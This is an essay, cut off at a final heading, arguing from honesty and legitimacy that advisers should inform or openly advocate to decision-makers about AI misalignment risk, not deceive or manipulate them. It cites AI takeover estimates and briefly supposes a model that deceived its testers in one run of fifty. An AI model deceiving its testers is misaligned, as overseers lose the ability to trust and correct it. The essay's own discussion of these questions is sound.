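# Informing or steering decision-makers about AI risk: the arguments from honesty and legitimacy

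## What it means to inform, to advocate and to steer

Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The harm could be catastrophic if the system were more capable than people at most kinds of work and its goals conflicted with human interests, because people might lose the ability to correct it or switch it off. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument as a chain of premises ending with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power, and gave a "highly-unstable" estimate of about 5 per cent for such a catastrophe by 2070. The estimate is a judgement that can't be checked against a record of past cases, and other careful people reach different ones.

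Most people who worry about AI risk can do little about it themselves. They depend on decision-makers, meaning anyone whose choice affects how AI is built or governed: a minister, a legislator, a company head, a voter. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, points out that most people do not want this outcome but that it could happen anyway, because decision-makers might not see the danger coming, or might see it and fail to coordinate. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) roughly estimates how the chance that AI systems take over depends on other people's will to act. His estimates run from 7 per cent in the most favourable scenario to 75 per cent where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who believes a spread even half that wide will see that what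 a minister hears could greatly affect the risk, and will be tempted to select what the minister hears.

### The minister and her adviser

A minister must decide whether to license a large training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. She has legitimate authority to decide this, meaning she has the right to decide for others, whether or not she decides well. Her adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and thinks that is reason enough to refuse. Equally well-informed colleagues give figures from 1 to 50 per cent. The adviser believes the minister will refuse only if she thinks the chance is above 30 per cent.

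Suppose she weighs the loss from a catastrophe, L, against the benefit of a run that goes well, B. If the chance of catastrophe is p, refusing makes sense when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B, so her break-even point is p = B / (B + L). A threshold of 30 per cent means that she counts the catastrophe as a little over twice as bad as the benefit is good. To want refusal at 10 per cent, the adviser must count it as more than nine times as bad. They could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about how to weigh the loss against the benefit. He can try to close the gap by arguing with her about the threshold, or he can leave the threshold alone and change her estimate of p.

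Some people doubt that the gap exists. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that she would expect the world in general to reject even a 1 per cent risk of destroying civilisation to get AI's benefits sooner. If the minister would reject it too, the adviser has no problem, because he can tell her the risk is 10 per cent and she will refuse. The example assumes that she is more willing to accept risk than that, or at least that he thinks she is.

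### What the adviser could do

Informing means giving someone an accurate picture, including the uncertainty, so that they can decide by their own aims. The adviser would be informing his minister if he reported the 10 per cent together with the range from 1 to 50, explained why his colleagues disagree, and stopped there. If he has read her correctly, she would then grant the licence. METR describes its own publications as a basis on which the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. Nobody calls informing dishonest, though some people concerned about AI call it unwise or insufficient. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes METR as its example and questions whether measurement does enough to make AI safer. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a post by a writer who takes the danger seriously, goes further and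 argues that a government or military that understood AI risk correctly might use that understanding to secure its own superiority.

The adviser could give the decision-maker the same report and add that he would refuse. This is open advocacy, which means arguing for a choice while being open about one's aims and reasons. He can question her threshold by asking whether she really thinks the catastrophe is only twice as bad as the benefit is good, and try to persuade her to lower the threshold to 10. Because she knows what he wants, she can discount what he says. Few people object to this, except when the adviser's job requires neutrality.

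The case is harder to classify when he leads with the most alarming tests. Suppose the report opens with a model that deceived its testers and doesn't give the 10 per cent until page nine. Every word is true, and the tests may belong at the front because they are the best evidence there is. But if he put them there because he expects them to move her past 30, he is steering, which means choosing what to say or do by whether it produces the choice he wants rather than by whether it gives a true picture. Another adviser could hand over the same document and be informing her, if he chose the order to give her a true picture.

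If the order works on her only because fright keeps her from considering the later pages, it is also manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including fixing someone's attention on a feared aspect of an option and heightening the fear. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body also work on the feelings, but they do not seem manipulative. On the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, the test is whether the emotion fits the situation. Some fear fits a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the adviser goes wrong if he tries to produce as much fear as would fit a 40 per cent chance.

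He could truthfully quote only the colleague who says 50. The minister will then conclude, as he intends, that informed opinion sits near 50. This is misleading, which means causing a false belief without asserting anything one believes false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar stock example. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for a fortnight. That is true, but she also went out with him last night. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, a page of extracts from that philosopher, classes such cases as deception, along with deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion, and reserves the word "lie" for statements the speaker believes false. Sissela Bok counts any intentionally deceptive statement as a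 lie, so by her definition the adviser would already be lying. The narrower definition is more useful for arguments about AI risk, because some of the people in them think it matters a great deal that they never say anything false.

He could say 40, but that would be a lie. The traditional definition of lying has four conditions, and "my estimate is 40 per cent" meets them all: he makes a statement, he believes it false, he addresses it to another person, and he intends that person to believe it. It is a lie even though 40 falls within his colleagues' range, because the statement is about his own estimate. The definition does not require the statement to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his captors to a cemetery where he believes his comrade is not hiding. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. Likewise, the adviser's 40 is a lie whether the training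 run ends in disaster, which would make the number look prescient, or goes well, which would not refute it.

Or the adviser could tell her nothing himself and arrange for a like-minded aide to choose what she reads. This is covert influence, meaning influence whose source, funding or purpose is hidden from the person it affects. Each paper on her desk may be sound, but she doesn't know that someone who wants her to refuse is picking them, so she cannot allow for that person's bias as she would with the open advocate. Covert influence and manipulation overlap, but each can occur without the other. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, yet people commonly count nagging as manipulation, and a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Similarly, the fear-first report can be manipulative even with the adviser's name on the cover, while the aide could, in principle,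 covertly supply a fair selection.

### Four positions

People who disagree about the adviser's duty fall roughly into four camps.

- **Inform and defer:** he should give an accurate assessment and leave the choice to her, because being right about a danger does not give him the right to decide.
- **Advocate openly:** he may campaign for refusal as long as his aims and his real estimate are in view.
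- **Choose words for effect without falsehood:** he may pick the emphasis, the order and the images that will move her, provided he asserts nothing untrue.
- **Deceive if the stakes require it:** a large enough catastrophe can justify a lie or a hidden hand.

| What the adviser does | Inform and defer | Advocate openly | Choose words for effect | Deceive if required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 10 per cent with the range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
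| Adds a recommendation to refuse | Only if she asks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leads with the most alarming tests | Only if they are the best evidence | Only if they are the best evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Quotes only the colleague who says 50 | No | No | Divided | If needed |
| Says 40 | No | No | No | If needed |
| Has an aide choose her reading | No | No | Divided | If needed |

The middle rows cause the most trouble, because a person can act on them and still truthfully claim never to have said anything false.

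People who would deceive decision-makers can hardly announce it, because a minister who knew that her advisers say 40 when they think 10 would divide their figures by four. Their position therefore tends towards what philosophers call esoteric morality, the view that some acts are right only if they, or the principles behind them, stay secret.

### Plato's lie and Schneider's bind

The idea that a good end can justify a falsehood is very old. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes telling the citizens of his ideal city that the earth bore them all, so they are brothers, but that the god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into their auxiliaries, and brass or iron into the farmers and craftsmen. He hopes the story will make them care more for the city and for one another. Such a falsehood, told to the public for the public's good, is now called a noble lie. McDavid (2025) explains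 in *The Noble Lie* that only a ruler may tell one, because the rulers of this city are philosophers, and their love of truth is what fits them to use falsehood well. This permission does not extend to the minister's adviser, who does not rule and would be deceiving the person who does.

The most quoted modern remark on the subject is milder, and has often been misquoted. In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that scientists owe the public the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but that they are also human beings who want to lower the risk of disastrous climate change and need media coverage to do it. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and make little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the balance "between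 being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the newspaper of the American Physical Society, attributed to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said them, as Simon admitted to the editor after the issue was printed. Schneider (1996) replied in the same newspaper that critics misrepresented him even when they quoted his real words, because they almost always left out the last line. He wrote that he had been complaining about soundbites and had campaigned against the idea that ends justify means. He proposed two ways out of the bind: finding metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with longer writings where anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He also urged scientists to warn their audiences that the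 odds are a scientific matter while "what to do" is a value choice.

He had already given an example of such a metaphor in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, the editorial in which he described the bind a year before the interview. He compared the weather to a throw of dice on which greenhouse gases have replaced some of the cold faces with hot ones. A listener understands from this that there is a danger, and also that one hot summer cannot prove the dice are loaded. In the same editorial, Schneider asks scientists who promote a world view to admit it openly, which puts him closer to open advocacy than his reputation suggests.

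In a letter to the newspaper, *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, Paul Roman objected that even the full quotation treats honesty as something to balance against results, when there is no alternative to being honest. The 1988 editorial does speak of trade-offs. But Schneider's reply explains "being honest" as covering all the caveats in depth, and a twenty-second broadcast can fall short of that without deceiving anyone. On this reading, Schneider was prepared to give up completeness, which Roman mistook for giving up truth. Even so, the phrase about doubts remains hard to defend. An adviser who leaves out the range from 1 to 50 leads the minister to think that the experts know more than they do.

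### The sceptic's doubt

Everyone has to leave things out, as Schneider's broadcasters did. A sceptic will say that the adviser never had a neutral option. He must report either a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe or a 90 per cent chance of none, and some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90 per cent survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Even if he gives both figures, he has to put one first. He must also decide which tests to describe, and even a selection of accurate facts can influence people. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste.

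METR (2025) faced this problem when it published a surprising result about AI tools and experienced programmers. Its staff wanted to head off predictable misreadings without distorting the result to fit their own worldview, which they called "a tricky balance". It is tricky because nobody can prevent a misreading without first deciding which reading is right. The sceptic concludes that if every report leans somewhere, "informing" is only a polite name for steering that the speaker approves of.

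The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation replies with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones, on his way to a job interview, cannot help bumping into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Similarly, the adviser cannot avoid influencing the minister, but that does not entitle him to choose the order of his pages to sway her. This reply preserves the distinction by basing it on the adviser's purpose. It helps the adviser more than the minister, because he can ask himself why he put the alarming tests first, while she can read the report but not his reasons for arranging it that way.

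## The honesty argument: what deception takes from the person deceived

Immanuel Kant's case against deception starts from the minister's ignorance of what her adviser is doing. Suppose the adviser says 40 and the minister refuses the licence. Kant would hold that the adviser had wronged her even if nobody ever found out and the refusal turned out to be wise.

### Why she cannot consent

Kant held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to choose one's ends by reasoning. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, spells out the steps, left largely implicit by Kant, that lead from this principle to a ban on lying. The steps apply to the adviser as follows.

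1. The adviser needs the minister's decision to get what he wants. He avoids using her as a mere means only if she could agree to the way he goes about it.
2. Nobody can agree to something without knowing what it is and having some power to stop it.
3. "My estimate is 40 per cent" deceives her only while she does not know it is a lie.
4. So she cannot agree to it.
5. Nor can she share his purpose. She believes she is stopping a run with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, when his real estimate is 10, a risk she would have accepted.

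The "cannot" in the fourth step is strict. Korsgaard imagines a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan next week, and a lender who sees through him but is happy for him to have the money. Even she cannot accept the false promise. If she tells him to forget the promise and take the money, she is giving him a present, and if she says nothing, she is only pretending to accept. Likewise, a minister who saw through the 40 and refused the licence anyway would be making her own decision.

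The minister who believes the 40 per cent figure still weighs the risk against the benefit, but the adviser has already worked out which figure will produce which answer. Korsgaard compares this to operating a machine by finding the right lever. Someone who lies to the minister uses her reason as a tool, much as someone who forces her uses her person as one. The adviser may be right that a threshold of 30 per cent is reckless, and he may argue with her about it for as long as she will listen, but on Kant's view her poor judgement would not justify the lie, because people who judge badly still have the right to decide.

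The lie also changes who is responsible for the result. If the adviser makes his case honestly and the minister decides badly, she is responsible for the decision. But if he lies to her, and the developer responds by moving the run to a country with laxer rules, where it goes wrong, he is responsible for that outcome and can hardly defend himself by saying that the choice was hers.

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that deception takes away anyone's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to choose, and that people who value their autonomy might welcome some manipulation, for instance in courtship. The minister does still choose, but her choice no longer gets her what she wants, because she wanted to refuse only risks above 30 per cent and has just refused one that her own adviser puts at 10 per cent.

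Kant's absolutism is a bigger difficulty. He thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Korsgaard thinks the argument from humanity does commit him to this. She thinks we need special principles for dealing with evil, because an ideal of how people should treat one another can't always guide us in a world where some people do evil. So the argument cannot rule out every lie to a minister, but it does identify a wrong that remains even when something else outweighs it. Korsgaard observes in *What's Wrong with Lying?* that many people feel guilty towards the person they have deceived even when the lie was justified, and may want to apologise.

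### Bok's test

Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) reaches a similar presumption with less theory. In *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Fullinwider paraphrases her starting point, which is a world where people do not normally tell the truth. You would have to check everything yourself, and you could never learn how, because you would have no reason to believe your schoolbooks. Everyone therefore gains from living among people who mostly tell the truth. The liar is a free rider who takes that gain and a little more, since her lie works only while most other people are honest. Bok objects that the liar has no reason to think herself special.

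The adviser who gives the figure of 40 is free-riding in this way, because ministers will believe it only if they can normally take experts at their word. Wright (2019), in a doctoral thesis on Kant, adds that people cannot give informed consent without access to expert knowledge that they can rationally trust. A lie that undermines this trust therefore threatens other decisions as well as the current one.

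Bok allows that some lies are justified, but she doesn't trust the liar to judge which. People planning a lie easily convince themselves that the cause is good, while the people they lie to almost never agree. She gives the example of a recruiter who invents unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees react. The recruiter is proud of the method, but she has never imagined her own boss hearing such a rumour while he decides whether to promote her. Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate, finds the same weakness in leaders who believe they are telling a noble lie, and adds that one lie sets a precedent for the next. In Nye's view, Franklin Roosevelt's 1941 lie about a German attack on the destroyer *Greer* set a low standard for Lyndon Johnson's embellished account of an attack on American ships in 1964.

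Bok therefore asks people who are tempted to lie to look for truthful alternatives first, then to weigh the likely benefits and harms, including harm to the general practice of truthfulness. They must then ask whether reasonable people would accept their justification. Where possible, they should present it to real people, including "persons of all allegiances" as well as their friends.

The adviser's case is weak from the start because he has a truthful alternative. He can report 10 per cent and argue that the minister accepts too much risk. If he replies that this won't work on her, he has to defend a rule such as "an adviser may quadruple his estimate when he thinks the minister is too tolerant of risk". He must defend it to the company applying for the licence, to the minister herself, and to the colleague who puts the chance at 1 per cent. That colleague could claim the same right to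 divide his own figure by four whenever he thought a minister too timid. People who already want the run refused might accept the rule, so Bok requires the adviser to justify it to others too.

Bok has a stricter requirement for deception by governments, which is that the public's elected representatives must debate the practice and agree to it beforehand. Unmarked police cars meet this requirement because drivers can know that such cars exist without knowing which ones they are. A policy of inflating risk estimates would stop working once it was announced. Edyvane (2015) objects in *The Ethics of Democratic Deceit* that the requirement also rules out deceptions that democracy may need. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, would have decided whether to retaliate if a Soviet nuclear strike had killed the prime minister. He publicly supported nuclear deterrence but later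 admitted that he would not have given the order. He could not have asked the public to approve this pretence without exposing it. Edyvane thinks Healey was justified, and even admirable.

Healey's case is a good reason to doubt that consent in advance is always necessary, but it does little to justify the adviser, who wants to deceive the person he is supposed to serve. Healey had to convince a foreign enemy, and he could not tell his own public the secret without also revealing it to the enemy.

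### Deceiving someone who answers to others

A person who believes a lie about her own affairs loses some control over them. When a minister is deceived, the people she decides for lose control as well. Edyvane quotes Bernard Williams, who describes democratic government as a trust that falsehood between trustee and people violates. Edyvane also gives Bok's example of the 1964 American election. Johnson's advisers had told him that escalation in Vietnam was inevitable, but he ran as the candidate of peace and won by a landslide, so the voters never had the chance to consent to the war or refuse it.

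Johnson deceived the voters directly, whereas the adviser would do it through the minister, who can be more convincing than the adviser because she believes what she is saying. Suppose a member of parliament asks the minister why she refused the licence, and she replies in good faith that her adviser put the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent. Parliament will probably leave it there. It should be debating whether the country ought to accept a 10 per cent risk for the sake of the benefits, but it doesn't know that the question has come up. Something similar may have happened before the Iraq War. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Thoughts on Government Lies* calls the intelligence findings behind the war "fixed", but allows that Colin Powell, then secretary of state, may have believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

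*Lying in Public Life*, a 1994 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, applies the point to testimony, arguing that constitutional government cannot function if one branch cannot rely on what officials from another tell it. The minister also cannot release her adviser from his duty by herself. A man may ask a friend to exaggerate the dangers of drink if that is what it takes to keep him sober, but if the minister privately gave her adviser the same permission, the people she answers to would have had no say in it. Company heads answer to their boards in a similar way. Voters answer to nobody in this way, but their votes bind one another, so a campaigner who deceives half of them may decide the outcome for the rest.

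### Misleading with true statements

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that, other things being equal, misleading is not morally preferable to lying, and that except in very special contexts a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. If she is right, the adviser would do no better by refusing to say 40 and truthfully quoting only the colleague who says 50, though many people would think better of him for it. In a much-discussed case that supports her view, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, in good health, and knows that he has since died. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would only mislead. The careful wording doesn't seem to benefit the woman.

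For the minister the careful version is worse. The truthful quotation points her to 50, which is further from the adviser's own view than his lie would have taken her. Kant's argument also applies to both, because selective quotation works only while she doesn't know that he has selected. Korsgaard reads Kant as objecting even to tidying up an anecdote, or placing a certain emphasis, to be sure of getting the reaction one wants. (Whether an adviser deceives anyone by merely keeping his own view to himself is a harder question.)

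Some defenders of the common view say that a misled person shares the blame because she drew the false conclusion herself. This argument is weak, since conversation is possible only if listeners assume that speakers are telling them what is relevant. A minister who hears one expert quoted is not careless to assume that he is representative, and some philosophers think misleading is worse than lying precisely because it exploits this additional trust. Alexander Pruss, in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, describes a woman who hides from a gunman and props her hat on a stick to draw his fire. She deceives him but betrays no trust, because she has given him no assurance. That seems right, but an adviser is speaking to someone who relies on what he tells her. Sam Berstler has argued that liars, unlike misleaders, act unfairly towards everyone who shares their language. Viebahn replies that some lies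 are not unfair in this way and that fairness is not the only difference between lying and misleading.

The best argument for the common view, at least for advisers, is that a rule against lying makes questions useful. If the adviser never asserts what he believes is false, the minister can ask, "Is that your own estimate?", and the adviser must either say 10 or visibly decline to answer. A liar could just give a false answer. The rule therefore helps anyone who knows to ask, but not a minister who has only twenty minutes and suspects nothing.

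Writers on LessWrong have argued over how much such a rule achieves. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out that people constantly select true statements for their effect, so someone who never lies may still be doing this with nearly everything he says. *On Lies and Liars* uses "lie" for any communication that predictably makes people more wrong, including omission and misdirection. This wider definition hides the difference that questions make, but it better describes what the minister loses.

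### Vivid stories and frightening demonstrations

The adviser might also sway the minister without causing any false belief. Suppose he gives her a vivid and accurate description of a model deceiving its testers, or lets her watch it happen. Whether this is manipulation depends on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of it into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

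If "bypassing reason" means something like a subliminal message, almost no influence qualifies, and the demonstration doesn't, because the minister sees it and thinks about it. If it means any influence that is not purely rational, the demonstration qualifies, but so does ordinary moral argument, such as appealing to the Golden Rule by asking her to imagine being on the receiving end.

The trickery account is more useful here. On this view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as an ill-fitting emotion (as in Noggle's test), a false belief, or too much attention to something that matters less. Suppose the model deceived its testers in one run out of fifty, and only after they had told it to pursue its goal at any cost. If the adviser shows the minister only that run, she will take it for normal behaviour. If he also tells her about the other forty-nine and the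 instruction, any fear she feels is a response to the facts. He still has to make sure she also attends to the rest of the evidence, because a gripping film can distract her from a dull table of results even if everything in the film is true. The political theorist Keith Dowding would also forbid persuaders in a democracy to appeal to emotions they do not share. An adviser who finds the demonstration unremarkable but shows it because it alarms ministers breaks this condition.

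Accounts of manipulation differ on what makes a state of mind faulty. Claudia Mills and Noggle judge it by what the manipulator believes, and Jason Hanna by what is actually the case. Suppose an adviser sincerely puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent and makes the minister as afraid as he thinks that warrants. He is not manipulating her by the first standard. By the second, whether he is depends on the true risk, which nobody knows. Only the first standard can guide him while he decides what to show her, but it also clears fanatics who are sincere. Michael Klenk's proposal partly addresses this problem. He thinks manipulators are negligent, in that they do not care whether their method reveals real reasons to the other person. A campaign that tests twenty clips on focus groups and keeps whichever raises support the most is manipulative in this sense, even if the clip is accurate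 and the staff believe every word.

On the pressure account, a manipulator attaches an unwelcome consequence to saying no. The standard example is a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient doesn't take the drug. A vivid story doesn't do this, but a demonstration might if the adviser then says that the minister must sign the refusal before she leaves the room or read in tomorrow's papers that she saw this and did nothing. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written after the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed the public, describes such scares as welcome opportunities to persuade people. It advises against pressing people for a quick decision and recommends letting them go away and think. It also warns against overstating certainty, partly because listeners conclude that nobody could really be that certain.

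Fear that fits the evidence is compatible with all of these accounts except the loosest version of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that Kant's very intellectual idea of reason could push his followers towards accepting only unemotional argument. That would misunderstand both fear and persuasion. A minister who hears that there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and feels nothing has probably not taken it in.

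### Spin that everyone expects

Some people will find this argument naive because politicians are used to lobbyists and expect everyone to exaggerate, so an adviser who exaggerates deceives nobody. This objection has some merit. Korsgaard accepts that false statements don't deceive in settings where people usually say false things, as when they tell jokes.

But if the minister divides the adviser's 40 by four, she arrives at 10 and grants the licence, and he has gained nothing by inflating the figure. He says 40 because he hopes she won't discount it, or won't discount it enough, so he can't defend himself by saying that she wasn't fooled.

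The objection is stronger if the decision-maker discounts everyone's figures. If she divides them all by four, she will take an honest 10 as 2.5, and the adviser has to say 40 to be understood. If both of them knew the discount, 40 would simply mean 10 between them. In practice she has no such fixed discount, least of all with experts whose sincere figures range from 1 to 50. The adviser would do better to tell her that he has not inflated the figure and show her how he reached it.

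A person can also expect to meet liars without agreeing to be lied to, as Korsgaard's lender does. The Los Angeles Times piece reports that in one poll during Virginia's 1994 Senate race, about 58 per cent of voters doubted that Oliver North would tell the truth, and almost as many doubted Charles Robb. It urges those voters to keep distinguishing proven lies from suspected ones, and habitual lying from a lapse. Bok likewise rejects the cynical idea that all politicians lie. According to Santa Clara University's *The Dangers of Political Lies*, she sees a notable difference between societies that honour truthfulness and those that do not. Edyvane thinks the public is too easy on spin in particular, because habitual spin shows disdain for the truth, whereas a politician who deceives reluctantly, seeing no other way, still recognises that truth matters.

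### Honesty towards the dishonest

The remaining objection is that honesty is owed only to people who deal honestly. A company head may be hiding test results, and a minister may be planning to quote the adviser out of context. Korsgaard partly agrees. She argues that a liar tries to use your honesty as a tool, and that you do not have to submit to that. She uses this argument to defend lying to the murderer at the door, who has to hide his purpose to learn anything by asking.

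But Korsgaard's permission to lie covers only lies that counteract a deception. It depends on the other person's methods, so it does not extend to people whose aims merely seem bad or reckless. Even where it applies, lying may be a poor choice. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. You see through him and could lie to get the money. She cannot show that this would be impermissible, but she thinks the best response is to tell him that you know what he is doing. That would be unsafe with a murderer, but an adviser who catches a company hiding its test results can usually tell both the company and the minister what they know.

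In AI policy, too, the objection is often aimed at the wrong person. A worried adviser may complain, perhaps rightly, that industry lobbyists mislead the minister every week. But if he responds by telling her 40, he is lying to her rather than to the lobbyists, and both he and they are now deceiving her.

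## The legitimacy argument: being right does not give the right to decide

Kant's objection to lying covers lies told to anyone who can reason. The argument from legitimacy depends instead on the minister's position, which gives her, and not her adviser, the right to decide.

1. Licensing the run exposes everyone to a risk, including people who would never agree to it, and refusing it costs people the benefits.
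2. The right decision depends on facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and on values, such as how bad it would be compared with the benefits.
3. Expertise in AI improves a person's judgement of the facts at most.
4. To settle the values for everyone else, a person needs a title that others can accept, and being right is not enough.
5. The minister has such a title because she answers to an elected parliament. The adviser has none.
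6. If he controls what she believes in order to fix her decision, he settles the values in her place.
7. So he may inform her and argue with her, but he may not decide the matter by controlling her beliefs.

The sixth premise holds even though the adviser changes only a number. The minister refuses when she hears a figure above 30 per cent. If the adviser multiplies his estimates by four, she will refuse whenever his real estimate is above 7.5 per cent. She will then be acting as if she thought a catastrophe about twelve times as bad as the benefit is good, when she actually thinks it a little over twice as bad. By giving her a false figure, he replaces her weighting with one that nobody in authority chose, whereas an open advocate would leave the weighting to her.

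### From expert to boss

The fourth premise comes from the philosopher David Estlund. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

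A doctor's right to make life-and-death decisions for patients comes mainly from their consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so in politics expertise alone would have to give someone the right to rule. Estlund tests this idea by supposing that one religion is true. If knowing the truth gave people the right to rule, its followers could govern everyone who honestly doubts it. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), he added that if the believers were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether they were right.

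He concludes that a justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. This excludes people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who think their race should rule the others, but includes many who are mistaken. The colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent may be badly wrong, but he is still qualified, so he can object to the adviser's taking charge. *Authority and Expertise* argues that, on some widely accepted assumptions about societies with many outlooks, citizens normally either have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. A minister faces a similar difficulty when experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 1 to 50 per cent.

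The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the debate, pointed out in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people too, and without knowing better. A panel of economists that stopped the majority from imposing a tariff would mostly be protecting consumers. The adviser could similarly say that he is only stopping the minister and the company from imposing a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it.

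This would be a very good defence only if refusing the licence harmed nobody. The run might have led to a treatment for someone who is dying now, and she has not agreed to go without it. Somebody has to weigh her loss against the risk to everyone, and the adviser who lies does this alone.

Estlund replied, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that he had never denied that there could be legitimate bosses. He denied only that "because I know best" was a satisfactory answer to what makes someone boss. Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), thought it a good deal more satisfactory than "because there are more of us", and suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. This is a reasonable suspicion, because someone must decide which views are qualified, and Estlund admits that the boundary needs work. But it does little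 to help the adviser, because any sensible boundary would include the minister and his more optimistic colleagues.

Estlund must still explain why anyone should respect the minister's decision when it is wrong. Fairness can't be the whole answer, since flipping a coin is fair too. He uses the jury as his model. The verdict of a properly conducted trial binds people, within limits, even when it is mistaken, because testimony, cross-examination and deliberation make trials better than chance at finding the guilty. A jailer may not release a prisoner just because he disagrees with the jury. Estlund thinks democratic decisions bind people in the same way, because the democratic procedure tends to produce good decisions and people with very different outlooks can accept it.

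On this account, deception undermines a decision's legitimacy even when the decision is right. A witness who lies to convict a man he knows to be guilty may get the right verdict, but he has corrupted the process that makes a verdict worth respecting. Similarly, if the adviser falsely says 40, the company that must obey the state's refusal can fairly complain that it was based on false evidence, even if refusing was wise.

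### Dahl's guardians

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined Plato's proposal that a trained elite, or "guardians", should rule. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, meaning the will to pursue the public good. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile and drew from the book, Dahl (1985) says that perhaps no other policies support the proposal as well as those on nuclear weapons, because few are so complex and none could affect so many people so badly. He still rejected rule by guardians, even for nuclear weapons.

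Dahl began with five moral questions: whether nuclear war can ever be justified, whether it may be threatened as a deterrent, when anyone may use nuclear weapons, what they may target, and when it would be better to surrender. Weapons experts have no special skill in answering these questions, and Dahl thought their training might even dull their moral sense.

More technical knowledge would not remove the difficulty. Dahl imagines a choice between two strategies. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly everyone in the United States dies. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Suppose the experts knew that the chance of war was exactly 10 per cent under the first and 50 per cent under the second. The expected deaths would be 10 per cent of the population under the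 first and 12.5 per cent under the second, which favours the first. Yet even with every factual question answered, someone who thinks the end of a nation is far worse than four separate losses of a quarter of its people could reasonably choose the second. The minister's adviser is in a similar position, with far less certain numbers.

Dahl also doubted that the experts had earned much trust even in their own field. Critics relying on common sense warned that if the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union would do the same. The United States went ahead, and the Soviet Union followed. In 1982 the American air defence command's warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply. These cases show that experts make mistakes, but not that voters would make fewer. Dahl quotes a remark more relevant to advisers, from the mathematician John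 Kemeny, who led the presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Kemeny had met scientists who presented as certain what they knew to be only small possibilities. He thought they had become partisans rather than impartial advisers, and that this made people distrust experts even when the evidence was overwhelming.

Dahl's last objection is that guardians would hold their power permanently, whereas a people that delegates a decision to experts can later take it back. He worried that delegation could turn into guardianship without anyone announcing it, because citizens who know too little to set the terms of the delegation have lost control, whatever the constitution says. In a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he warns that the outward forms of democracy may then "clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". The lying adviser creates a small regime of this kind,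 because neither the minister nor parliament can overrule a decision they don't know he made.

Part of Dahl's case applies poorly to extreme dangers. He says that a people's freedom to make mistakes is also a chance to learn. People can learn from a bad budget, but not from a mistake that kills everyone. If the adviser is right about the stakes, he has a better excuse for impatience than most would-be guardians have had.

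### Ngo's warning to the safety community

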